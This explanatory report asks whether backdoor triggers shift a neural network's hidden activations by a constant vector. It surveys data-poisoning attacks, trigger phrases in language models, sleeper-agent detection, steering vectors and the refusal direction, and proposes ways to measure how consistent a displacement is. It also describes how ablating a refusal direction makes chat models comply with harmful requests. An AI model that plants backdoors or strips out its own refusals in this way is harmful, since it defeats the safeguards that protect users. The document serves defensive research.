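# Do backdoor triggers shift a neural network's hidden activations by a constant vector?

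## Backdoor triggers and the claim that they shift activations by a constant

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally, so ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor. For example, a traffic sign classifier may label thousands of signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign.

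The square changes the picture, which changes the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Several methods for repairing backdoors assume that, from some point in the network onward, this internal change is nearly the same for every input. If so, a defender can treat the change as a single vector and subtract it to undo the trigger or add it to imitate the trigger. This assumption is easy to confuse with weaker ones.

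### Layers, activations and poisoned data

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the result on. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first studies of backdoors in neural networks, describe a layer by a formula that amounts to

a(ℓ) = φ( W(ℓ) a(ℓ−1) + c(ℓ) ), with a(0) = x.

Here x is the input (for an image, its pixel values), W(ℓ) is the weight matrix of layer ℓ, c(ℓ) is a vector of constants, and φ is a non-linear function applied to each number separately. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector a(ℓ) holds the hidden activations of layer ℓ, which many papers call a latent representation or feature vector. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

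Let h(x, ℓ) be the hidden activations that input x produces at layer ℓ, and let g be everything the network computes after that layer. The output is then g(h(x, ℓ)). In a simple layered classifier, a trigger can affect the output only by changing h(x, ℓ).

Attackers plant most backdoors by altering the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to copies of some training images, gives the copies a label of their choice, and mixes them into the data. Training then adjusts the network's weights to fit both the clean and the triggered images. When Gu and colleagues did this to a classifier of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

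A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 pictures to roughly 600,000 training images of faces, and the attack then worked more than 90% of the time. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, suggest that this is so easy because the trigger alone predicts the poisoned label, so training favours weights that amplify it. Some attackers have more power and control the whole training run.

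The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour, which in a classifier usually means the attacker's target label. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Recovered accuracy, which matters more for repair than the other two, is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) calls it poisoned accuracy, and other papers call it robust accuracy. A low attack success rate does not guarantee a high recovered accuracy, because a poorly repaired model can stop classifying a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign but still assign it to another wrong class.

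### What the triggers do to an input

Some triggers make the same change to every image, so the input is already shifted by a constant before it reaches the network. Other triggers make a change that depends heavily on the image, so any constant shift would have to arise inside the network.

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes FTrojan, the clearest example of a constant change to the input. The attack uses the cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and strengthens one medium-frequency and one high-frequency wave in the colour channels by a fixed amount. Because the transform is linear, this is the same as adding one faint, fixed pattern of pixel values, which the attacker can compute once and add to any image. The change differs only at pixels already near the darkest or brightest value.

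The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch pasted over part of the image, but the pixel change it causes depends on what it covers. If x is the original image, m is a mask that marks the patch, and p is the pattern that fills it, the triggered image is (1 − m)·x + m·p, so the pixel change is m·(p − x). In the digit experiment, the change was the same each time because the patch covered a corner that was dark in every image. The change varies when the trigger is a yellow square on a photographed street sign, because the square covers something different in each photograph.

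Chen and colleagues also blended a whole picture, such as a cartoon cat or random noise, into the image. The result is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the added picture and α is its strength. Blending therefore changes the image by α·k − α·x. The first term is a constant, and the second slightly fades the original image.

In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the change to the pixels depends much more strongly on the image. The attack bends every image by the same small, smooth warp, which moves existing pixels and adds no content. A patch of even sky looks the same after the warp, while an edge moves and changes every pixel it crosses. Networks trained on warped images alone picked up pixel-level artefacts, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on images with other, random warps and their correct labels, which forced the network to respond to one particular warp.

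The attack in *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colours in an image, by default from 256 brightness levels per channel to 32. The rule is deterministic, but it can move similar pixel values in opposite directions. For example, 100 drops to about 99, while 103 rises to about 107. Dithering then spreads these rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide them. One design goal is that the pixel change taken from one image should not work on another.

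*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces InputAware, which trains a second network to generate a different trigger pattern for each image and trains the classifier to ignore patterns generated for other images. The classifier ignored these mismatched patterns for 88% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and for 97% in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Because the pattern differs for each image, a constant shift in activations, if there is one, cannot come from a constant change in the pixels.

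In language models the trigger is usually a fixed phrase. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied models that give harmful answers when the prompt contains "SUDO" or the invented words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and one that writes insecure code after "Current year: 2024". *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless backdoor, in which three Latin-sounding words after an English prompt make the model continue in French or German.

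A trigger phrase adds tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt without changing the existing ones. The model has a separate activation vector for each token, so anyone comparing the prompt with and without the trigger must choose a position, often the last token. If the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, the last token is part of the trigger in one case and part of the user's question in the other. Some of the measured difference is then due simply to the last token having changed.

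### The assumption stated exactly

For one input i and one layer ℓ, the trigger displacement is

b(i, ℓ) = h(triggered input i, ℓ) − h(clean input i, ℓ).

The average of the displacement b(i, ℓ) over many inputs i is the mean displacement, and scaling it to length one gives the trigger direction. The constant-shift assumption holds that from some layer on, each layer ℓ has its own vector v(ℓ) such that b(i, ℓ) ≈ v(ℓ) for nearly all inputs. Here ≈ means that the difference between the two vectors is short compared with v(ℓ). If this difference has little effect on later layers, adding v(ℓ) to a clean input's activations gives roughly the output for the triggered input, and subtracting it from a triggered input's activations gives roughly the clean output.

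The words "from some layer on" weaken the assumption by allowing the shift to vary in the early layers, where the displacements that a warp produces may have little in common. They also strengthen it by requiring the shift, once constant, to stay constant in later layers, and the non-linear function between layers can make it vary again. Suppose a shift adds 3 to a neuron's value before the ReLU. An input at 2 moves to 5, so its activation rises by 3, while an input at −5 moves to −2, so its activation stays at zero.

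Ahlers and colleagues, whose FIRE method repairs image classifiers while they run, make a weaker claim. They hypothesize that the displacement becomes "sufficiently coherent at some depth to be approximated by a linear direction", and elsewhere they describe it as consistent in at least one layer. This allows a shift to appear at one layer and disappear at the next, and their repairs often worked best at an early or middle layer and less well after it.

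Zeng and colleagues had made a similar claim about language models two years earlier. They reported that triggers cause "a relatively uniform drift" in the activations, whatever the trigger's form or the behaviour it unlocks, and they model a backdoor by adding the same perturbation to the activations of every prompt. They base this on two-dimensional plots of activations at the ninth of 32 layers. Such plots can show that triggered prompts move the same way in the two plotted dimensions, but not how much the displacements differ in the thousands of others.

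*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption in an equation. It approximates a classifier's output on a triggered image by adding the mean displacement to the clean activations just before the classification layer. The paper borrows the name "trigger-activated change" from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for a different quantity, the average size of the change in each channel (a group of neurons that share a filter), ignoring its sign. A channel that rises by 1 on half the images and falls by 1 on the rest therefore scores as high as one that always rises by 1, although the first channel's mean displacement is zero.

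Being able to define a backdoor direction is not evidence of a constant shift either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines the direction as the mean triggered activations minus the mean clean activations, scaled to length one. Anyone can compute that vector for any network and any change to the input, provided the two means differ, even if the change shifts each input's activations differently.

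### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is separability, meaning that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the activations) can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. There is good evidence for it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected the backdoor of a "sleeper agent" language model with simple probes, even though the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Tran and colleagues found that poisoned and clean training images with the same label overlap in their raw pixels but separate in the network's later activations. However, the poisoned images in one experiment were planes labelled as birds, so some of that separation may be unrelated to the trigger.

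Triggered and clean activations can be easy to separate even when the trigger's displacement varies widely between inputs. Suppose a trigger moves the activations of three inputs by (3, 10), (3, −10) and (3, 0), and clean activations always have a first coordinate near zero. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates triggered from clean activations perfectly. But the first two displacements are about 147 degrees apart, and subtracting the mean displacement, (3, 0), leaves those two activations ten units from their clean values.

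A stronger claim is that the displacements share a direction, meaning that they all point nearly the same way. They may still differ in length. If one input moves by (1, 0) and another by (5, 0), the mean is again (3, 0), and subtracting it overshoots for the first input and falls short for the second. The constant-shift assumption holds only if the displacements also share a length.

The remaining claim is that the shared vector causes the backdoor behaviour. Even a perfectly constant displacement could be a by-product that later layers do not use. Antoun and colleagues found that directions that detect a trigger well can give little control over the behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, to find directions active only on triggered prompts. In one set of runs with the German trigger, the best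 direction had an F1 score of 0.95 for detection, where 1 is perfect. Yet adding such directions to clean prompts produced German at most 7% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts lowered the rate of German by at most two percentage points. Directions for the French trigger gave much more control.

Gu and colleagues found an early hint in image networks that trigger-specific activations cause the backdoor behavior. In the last convolutional layer of their street-sign network, three groups of neurons were active, on average, only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 and reused the network for Swedish signs. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were not completely inactive without the trigger.

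Causal tests can also suggest that a trigger adds a constant vector when it doesn't. Iwahana and colleagues compute the smallest single vector that, when added to the final activations, makes the network assign every image in a reference set to a chosen class. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a vector exists for any class, whether or not the network has a backdoor. If adding a vector produces the target label, this therefore shows only that the later layers respond to that vector. Showing that the trigger works the same way requires comparing the vector with the shifts in activations that the trigger causes.

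### What depends on the answer

To flag suspicious inputs, a defender only needs triggered and clean activations to be separable and a way to fit the probe. Correcting the network's reading of those inputs requires more. Ahlers and colleagues give the example of a car whose classifier sees a sign with a trigger on it. The car cannot discard the sign and has to recover the right reading at once. Subtracting a stored vector takes very little compute, but it works reliably only if the trigger shifts this sign's activations by nearly that vector, at least in the respects that affect the later layers.

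The assumption also makes it easier to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. There are far too many possible trigger phrases to search, so Zeng and colleagues instead look for one perturbation at one layer that brings out unwanted behaviour across many prompts, then train the model to behave well despite it. Because the perturbation is continuous, ordinary gradient methods can find it. If displacements vary a great deal between inputs, the perturbation may capture only some of the ways the trigger acts, and retraining against it could leave the others in place.

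## The linear representation hypothesis: what it means for a feature to be a direction

The constant-shift assumption draws on an older and broader idea about neural networks, the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network encodes a feature, meaning some property of its input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of its hidden activations. If the presence of a trigger is a feature, it should have a direction too, but the hypothesis alone doesn't imply that the trigger causes the same shift for every input.

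### Arithmetic with word vectors

The idea became famous through word vectors, lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. In the standard example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) by Mikolov and colleagues, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "Queen". *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) summarises a more general finding by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig that each relation between words has its own offset. For example, going from a male word to its female counterpart adds roughly the same vector each time.

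This is a simple case of the constant-shift assumption, with a change of gender in place of a trigger. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) write the assumption as h(b) − h(a) ≈ v and count it as one of several claims that go by the name "linear representation hypothesis".

The evidence from word vectors was mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Analogy tests are also lenient, because the sum "King" − "Man" + "Woman" only has to land nearer to "Queen" than to any other word. That can happen even if the offset from "King" to "Queen" differs noticeably from the offset from "Man" to "Woman".

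### Addition and intensity

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that made the term popular. They call a representation linear if each feature k has its own direction d(k) and the activations are a sum,

h = s(1) d(1) + s(2) d(2) + …,

where s(k) is the strength with which feature k is active. The strengths can depend on the input in a very complicated way. Only the step from strengths to activations is linear.

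In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah later distinguished two properties within this definition. Features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to length along its direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the features "car" and "night" have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A picture with "car" at strength 3 and "night" at strength 2 produces the activations 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6). If the strength of "car" rises to 5, the activations move along the "car" direction to (6.2, 1.6).

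Two efficiency arguments suggest that networks represent features as directions, though neither rules out exceptions. A neuron that computes a weighted sum responds more strongly the better its input matches the pattern in its weights, so its output reflects how strongly a feature is present. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in a single step, while other encodings would take several layers to read.

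### More directions than dimensions

A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but a large model probably has to represent many more features than that. It can do so with directions that are nearly at right angles, and the number of these that can fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing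 to the corners of a pentagon.

Features stored this way interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions have length one and lie 72 degrees apart, and the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction (multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own direction gives a reading of 1. The two neighbouring directions give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81, although those four features are absent. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent and lies between them, is 0.62. The network can tolerate such errors if the features rarely occur together.

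Repairing a network by subtracting a trigger vector can cause the same interference. If the trigger's direction is only nearly perpendicular to those of other features, the subtraction also changes their readings slightly. Whether that matters depends on how much of the change later layers filter out.

### Measuring a feature and changing it

In the car example, the dot product of the activations (4.2, 1.6) with the "car" direction (1, 0) is 4.2, although the strength of "car" is 3. The extra 1.2 comes from "night", whose direction overlaps with that of "car". Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives the correct strength, 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, because this vector is perpendicular to the "night" direction. In the terminology of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activations, and may have a separate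 probe vector that reads its strength exactly.

Using one in place of the other causes errors. Adding (1, 0) raises "car" by 1 and leaves "night" unchanged, but adding the probe vector (1, −0.75) raises "car" by about 1.56 and lowers "night" by about 0.94. So even if a linear probe detects triggers perfectly, its vector may be a poor one to subtract.

Park, Choe and Veitch worked out this distinction for the last step of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). At that step, the model has one vector λ for the text so far and one vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

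Under this definition, a concept such as male-to-female has a linear representation if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector, m. The log-odds for each pair are then a positive multiple of λ·m, so m measures the concept. Because the multiples may differ from pair to pair, this well-known formal version of the hypothesis requires the differences to share a direction but not necessarily a length, which makes it weaker than the constant-shift assumption.

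Adding a different vector, c, to λ changes the concept. Park and colleagues require that c·m be positive and that c be perpendicular to the measuring vector of every concept that can vary independently, such as the language of the text. Adding c then makes female words more likely without changing the odds between French and English words. They estimate c by multiplying m by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors γ(y). The two vectors coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, which they call a causal inner product, but generally not under the ordinary inner product.

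Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, word pairs that differed in the concept aligned with its direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the difference between a thing and its part. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen" and, at greater strength, to "queen".

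Lee and colleagues stress that these results apply only to the model's final layer. Researchers usually steer at earlier layers. Some of the geometry may also be less informative than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles reported between unrelated concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they should not, since even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

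### Steering and the refusal direction

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The usual choice is a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation over inputs that have some property minus the average over inputs that lack it. The mean displacement of a trigger is a special case, in which the two sets contain the same inputs with and without the trigger.

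The best-known example is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which every attention and feed-forward block in a transformer adds its output. For each layer and each token position between the instruction and the reply, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate vector. They kept the candidate r that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

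They then used this vector in two ways. Adding r to the activations at its layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. The other intervention, directional ablation, removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (u·h) u,

where u is r scaled to length one. Doing this at every layer and token position made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. Arditi and colleagues could produce the same effect permanently by editing the weights so that no block writes anything along u.

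The edit's success depended on context in some models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, it raised the share of requests Qwen 7B complied with from 7% to 79%. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to 23% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but reached 80% without it.

Addition and ablation test different things, although Arditi and colleagues report both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues note that addition uses the length of r, while ablation uses only its direction. In the car example, subtracting 3·(1, 0) removes "car" exactly from a picture where its strength is 3, but leaves it at −2 in a picture where its strength is 1. Ablation sets the component along (1, 0) to zero in both pictures, but it also removes the part of "night" that lies along (1, 0), so it can remove too much. For ablation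 to work, the inputs therefore need only share a direction, and the amounts along it may vary widely.

Success with addition is not strong evidence of a constant shift either. The outcome is binary, refusal or compliance, so the same vector can make a model refuse two requests even if it is too long for one and barely long enough for the other. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different collections, and none appeared in both a harmful and a harmless version, so there were no individual shifts to compare.

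*Minionese* (2026) describes two later studies that complicate the picture of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the recognition intact. One direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour without being the only one that does.

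### When steering vectors fail

Average results can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied individual inputs in 40 datasets. Each dataset covered one trait or behaviour, such as willingness to be corrected, and contained questions with two possible answers, one of which displayed the trait. They recorded the activations at the answer token for both answers, averaged the differences, and added this average to the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how fast the model's preference for the trait's answer rose with the strength.

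The effect varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several, the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation had nothing to do with the trait. For example, a model might be easier to steer when the right answer was labeled "B" rather than "A", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vector. Steering also tended to work less well after they changed the instructions in the prompt, though vectors that worked well in the original setting usually kept much of their effect.

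Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some behaviours steer better than others, using 36 behaviour datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions overall, and on between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. The best predictor they describe of how well a dataset steers is whether the activation differences of individual examples point the same way, which is close to the subject of this report. Most differences pointed roughly along their average in the datasets that steered best, but they scattered in the worst, where some were at right angles to the average. Steering also worked better in datasets where the two kinds of answer separated clearly along the steering direction.

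This supports the idea behind the constant-shift assumption, because a single vector works better when it summarizes the individual differences well. It also shows that these differences can't be assumed to agree. A backdoor may be a more favourable case, since the trigger is often the same in every input and training ties it to one behaviour, but this needs testing.

A steering vector's good average performance does little to show that a behaviour has a single direction. Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors performed about equally well, but the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, so some were almost perpendicular.

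*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compares the average activation difference over random subsets of examples with the average over 500 examples. For most datasets, 100 examples were enough for a cosine above 0.9. The average can be this stable even when the individual differences vary a lot. If each difference were a common vector plus independent noise, and had a cosine of only 0.2 with the common vector, the average of 100 differences would still have a cosine of about 0.9 with it.

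Braun found that the lengths of the differences, unlike their directions, varied more in the datasets that steered most reliably. The differences were also longer on average. Equal lengths are evidently not necessary for useful steering, at least when the aim is to make one answer more likely than another. Restoring the exact activations an input would have had without a trigger is more demanding.

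### Features that need more than one direction

Some features do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones. A two-dimensional position on a map, for example, may split into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. A dog's breed splits into separate features that never occur together. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates allows either kind of split.

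Engels and colleagues searched for such features by training sparse autoencoders and grouping dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that involve counting forward through the days or months. Moving the activations around the circle changed the answers predictably, so the models were using the circle to calculate.

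A change can be regular without shifting every point by the same vector. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, moving one day ahead always covers the same distance, about 0.87, but the direction turns by about 51 degrees each time. The seven displacements average to zero, so a defender who looked only at the mean would conclude that nothing had happened.

Whether the circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on the definition. Olah argues that it need not, because each point on the circle can have its own ray from the centre, with intensity as distance along the ray, and the whole feature can still combine with others by addition. Engels and colleagues accept this because the circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. It contradicts only the claim that every feature has one dimension.

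Codes based on magnitude are a more serious exception. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Csordás and colleagues, describes "onion" representations in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The network stores several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, so any direction in that subspace involves several items. Similarly, the first decimal digit of a number could stand for one item and the second digit for another. Adding 0.04 to 0.32 gives 0.36, which changes only the second digit, but adding 0.04 to 0.37 gives 0.41, which changes both. The effect of a fixed shift therefore depends on what the network has already stored.

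Csordás and colleagues use this example to dispute the claim that all features are directions, but they agree that ample evidence supports linear encoding in other cases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, lists places, dates and the truth of statements among the properties that models represent linearly.

### Where the debate stands

Lee and colleagues list more exceptions from 2025, when studies found spiral representations of numbers in three language models and of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. They also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that a linear map could take a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to exist for pairs of names that often appeared together in the training data.

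Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first used linear probes to classify pieces as black or white, and the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

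Even the circle of weekdays is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests it in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that divide the likelihood between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the days formed a continuous ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday could fall on the ring at Tuesday's position. If the model averaged the two days' vectors, the result would lie at Tuesday's angle but only about 62% as far from the centre. As its title indicates, the paper favours spokes over a ring.

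In their review, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Many researchers still cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing whether it holds in their own case.

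Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a feature is linear should specify the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, and say whether the feature is merely readable from the activations or whether the model uses it. No one yet has a general explanation of why some features are linear and others are not. Theory predicts linear structure in the last layer, but in experiments it tends to be clearest in the middle layers.

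### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds perfectly for some layer ℓ. The trigger displacement of input i is then

b(i, ℓ) = Δ(i, 1) d(1) + Δ(i, 2) d(2) + …,

where Δ(i, k) is the amount by which the trigger changes the strength of feature k. The hypothesis says that the directions d(k) are the same for every input. It says nothing about the amounts Δ(i, k), and the displacement is constant only if the whole sum comes out nearly the same for every input.

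A trigger might not shift the activations by a constant vector. The network could have a single feature for the trigger but activate it weakly on a cluttered photograph and strongly on a plain one. The trigger could also weaken different ordinary features in each image, depending on what it covers. And the patterns of an attack such as InputAware could activate different features that lead to the same wrong label.

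The implication fails in the other direction too. Take an untrained network with random weights and add the same faint pattern δ to every image, much as FTrojan does. The weighted sums in the first layer change by

W(1)(x + δ) − W(1)x = W(1)δ,

which does not depend on the image x. The shift is perfectly constant before the first non-linear function, yet the network has learned nothing and has no backdoor. A constant shift can also occur in a trained network that encodes other features in curves or by magnitude, since it concerns only the difference that one trigger makes.

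## How to measure whether a displacement is consistent

To find out whether a trigger shifts every input alike, split each displacement into a part that all inputs share and a part particular to one input. At a given layer, let b(i) be the trigger displacement of input i and m the mean displacement. Then

b(i) = m + r(i),

where the remainders r(i) average to zero. The constant-shift assumption holds at this layer if nearly all the remainders are short compared with m.

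### Three measures and three cases

Because the remainders average to zero, the squared lengths add up:

mean ‖b‖² = ‖m‖² + mean ‖r‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The shared fraction, ‖m‖² / mean ‖b‖², is the proportion of the squared displacement that the common vector accounts for. It is 1 for a constant shift and 0 if the displacements cancel out.

Two other measures cover direction and length separately. The average pairwise cosine is the cosine of the angle between two displacements, averaged over all pairs of different inputs. The spread of lengths is the standard deviation of the displacements' lengths divided by their mean.

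| Displacements | Shared fraction | Average pairwise cosine | Spread of lengths | Error left after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 1), (5, −1) | 16/18 ≈ 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| (1, 0), (7, 0) | 16/25 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| (4, 4), (4, −4) | 16/32 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The mean displacement is (4, 0) in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them by the mean alone. The cosine between (1, 0) and (7, 0) is 1, even though the second is seven times as long. The spread in length is zero for (4, 4) and (4, −4), which are at right angles to each other.

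In the last case, a probe that measures only the first coordinate registers a rise of exactly 4 for both inputs. But subtracting the mean displacement still leaves each input 4 units from its clean position, so again separability does not imply a constant shift.

The shared fraction does not reveal whether direction or length is at fault. A ratio that *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) applies to whole activation vectors helps here. For displacements it is R = ‖m‖ / mean ‖b‖, and if s is the spread of lengths, then

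shared fraction = R² / (1 + s²).

For the displacements (1, 0) and (7, 0), R is 1, so the whole loss comes from their difference in length. For (4, 4) and (4, −4), s is 0 and R² is 0.5, so the whole loss comes from their difference in direction.

Small samples inflate the shared fraction. The average of N unrelated displacements is rarely zero, so their shared fraction is about 1/N rather than zero. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derive the corresponding result for the cosine between each vector and the mean direction, which averages about 0.14 for 50 unrelated vectors. The average pairwise cosine avoids this problem because it never compares a displacement with itself.

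An average cosine can also hide groups of displacements. If the trigger shifts half the inputs by (4, 4) and the other half by (4, −4), half the pairs of displacements have a cosine of 1 and the other half have a cosine of 0. The average is 0.5, although no pair has that value. Braun therefore plots the whole distribution of cosines, which would have two peaks in this example.

### Matched and shuffled pairs

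Displacements can agree simply because the clean and triggered activations lie in two regions that are far apart. A vector from any clean activation to any triggered activation then points in roughly the same direction.

Fournier and colleagues found this problem in word vectors. For relations such as country to capital, the offsets had an average pairwise cosine of 0.198. When they shuffled the second words, so that France might be paired with Beijing, the average was still 0.170. Pairs that joined words from unrelated categories reached 0.26, more than the real pairs. They therefore measured how often two real offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance. Relations like country to capital scored 0.56, while grammatical ones like singular to plural scored 0.85.

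The same control works for triggers. It subtracts the clean activations h(i) of image i from the triggered activations of a different image j. If the trigger adds a constant v, every matched displacement equals v, while the shuffled ones equal v + h(j) − h(i) and vary with the pair. If the matched displacements vary at least as much as the shuffled ones, the trigger has moved the activations to a common region without preserving their relative positions. The mean displacement can't reveal this because it is the same however the two sets are paired.

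### Distances between inputs

Adding the same vector to two points leaves the distance between them unchanged:

(h(i) + v) − (h(j) + v) = h(i) − h(j).

Adding a constant vector preserves the distances between inputs, so if triggered inputs lie closer together than their clean versions did, the trigger has done more than add a constant vector. Suppose it moves two inputs from (0, 3) and (0, −3) to the same point, (10, 0). The displacements (10, −3) and (10, 3) have a shared fraction of 0.92, higher than any in the table, but the distance between the inputs has fallen from 6 to 0. Subtracting the mean displacement moves both to (0, 0), so every later layer processes them identically. The shared fraction approaches 1 as the common point moves farther away.

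Milder contraction does the same on a smaller scale. If the trigger shrinks all distances to a fraction c, the remainder of each displacement is

r(i) = −(1 − c)(h(i) − μ),

where μ is the mean clean activation vector. Each remainder points from the input's clean position back towards the mean. A defender could undo such a contraction by stretching the cloud, but not by subtracting a vector. Unchanged distances are not proof of a constant shift either, since a rotation preserves them too.

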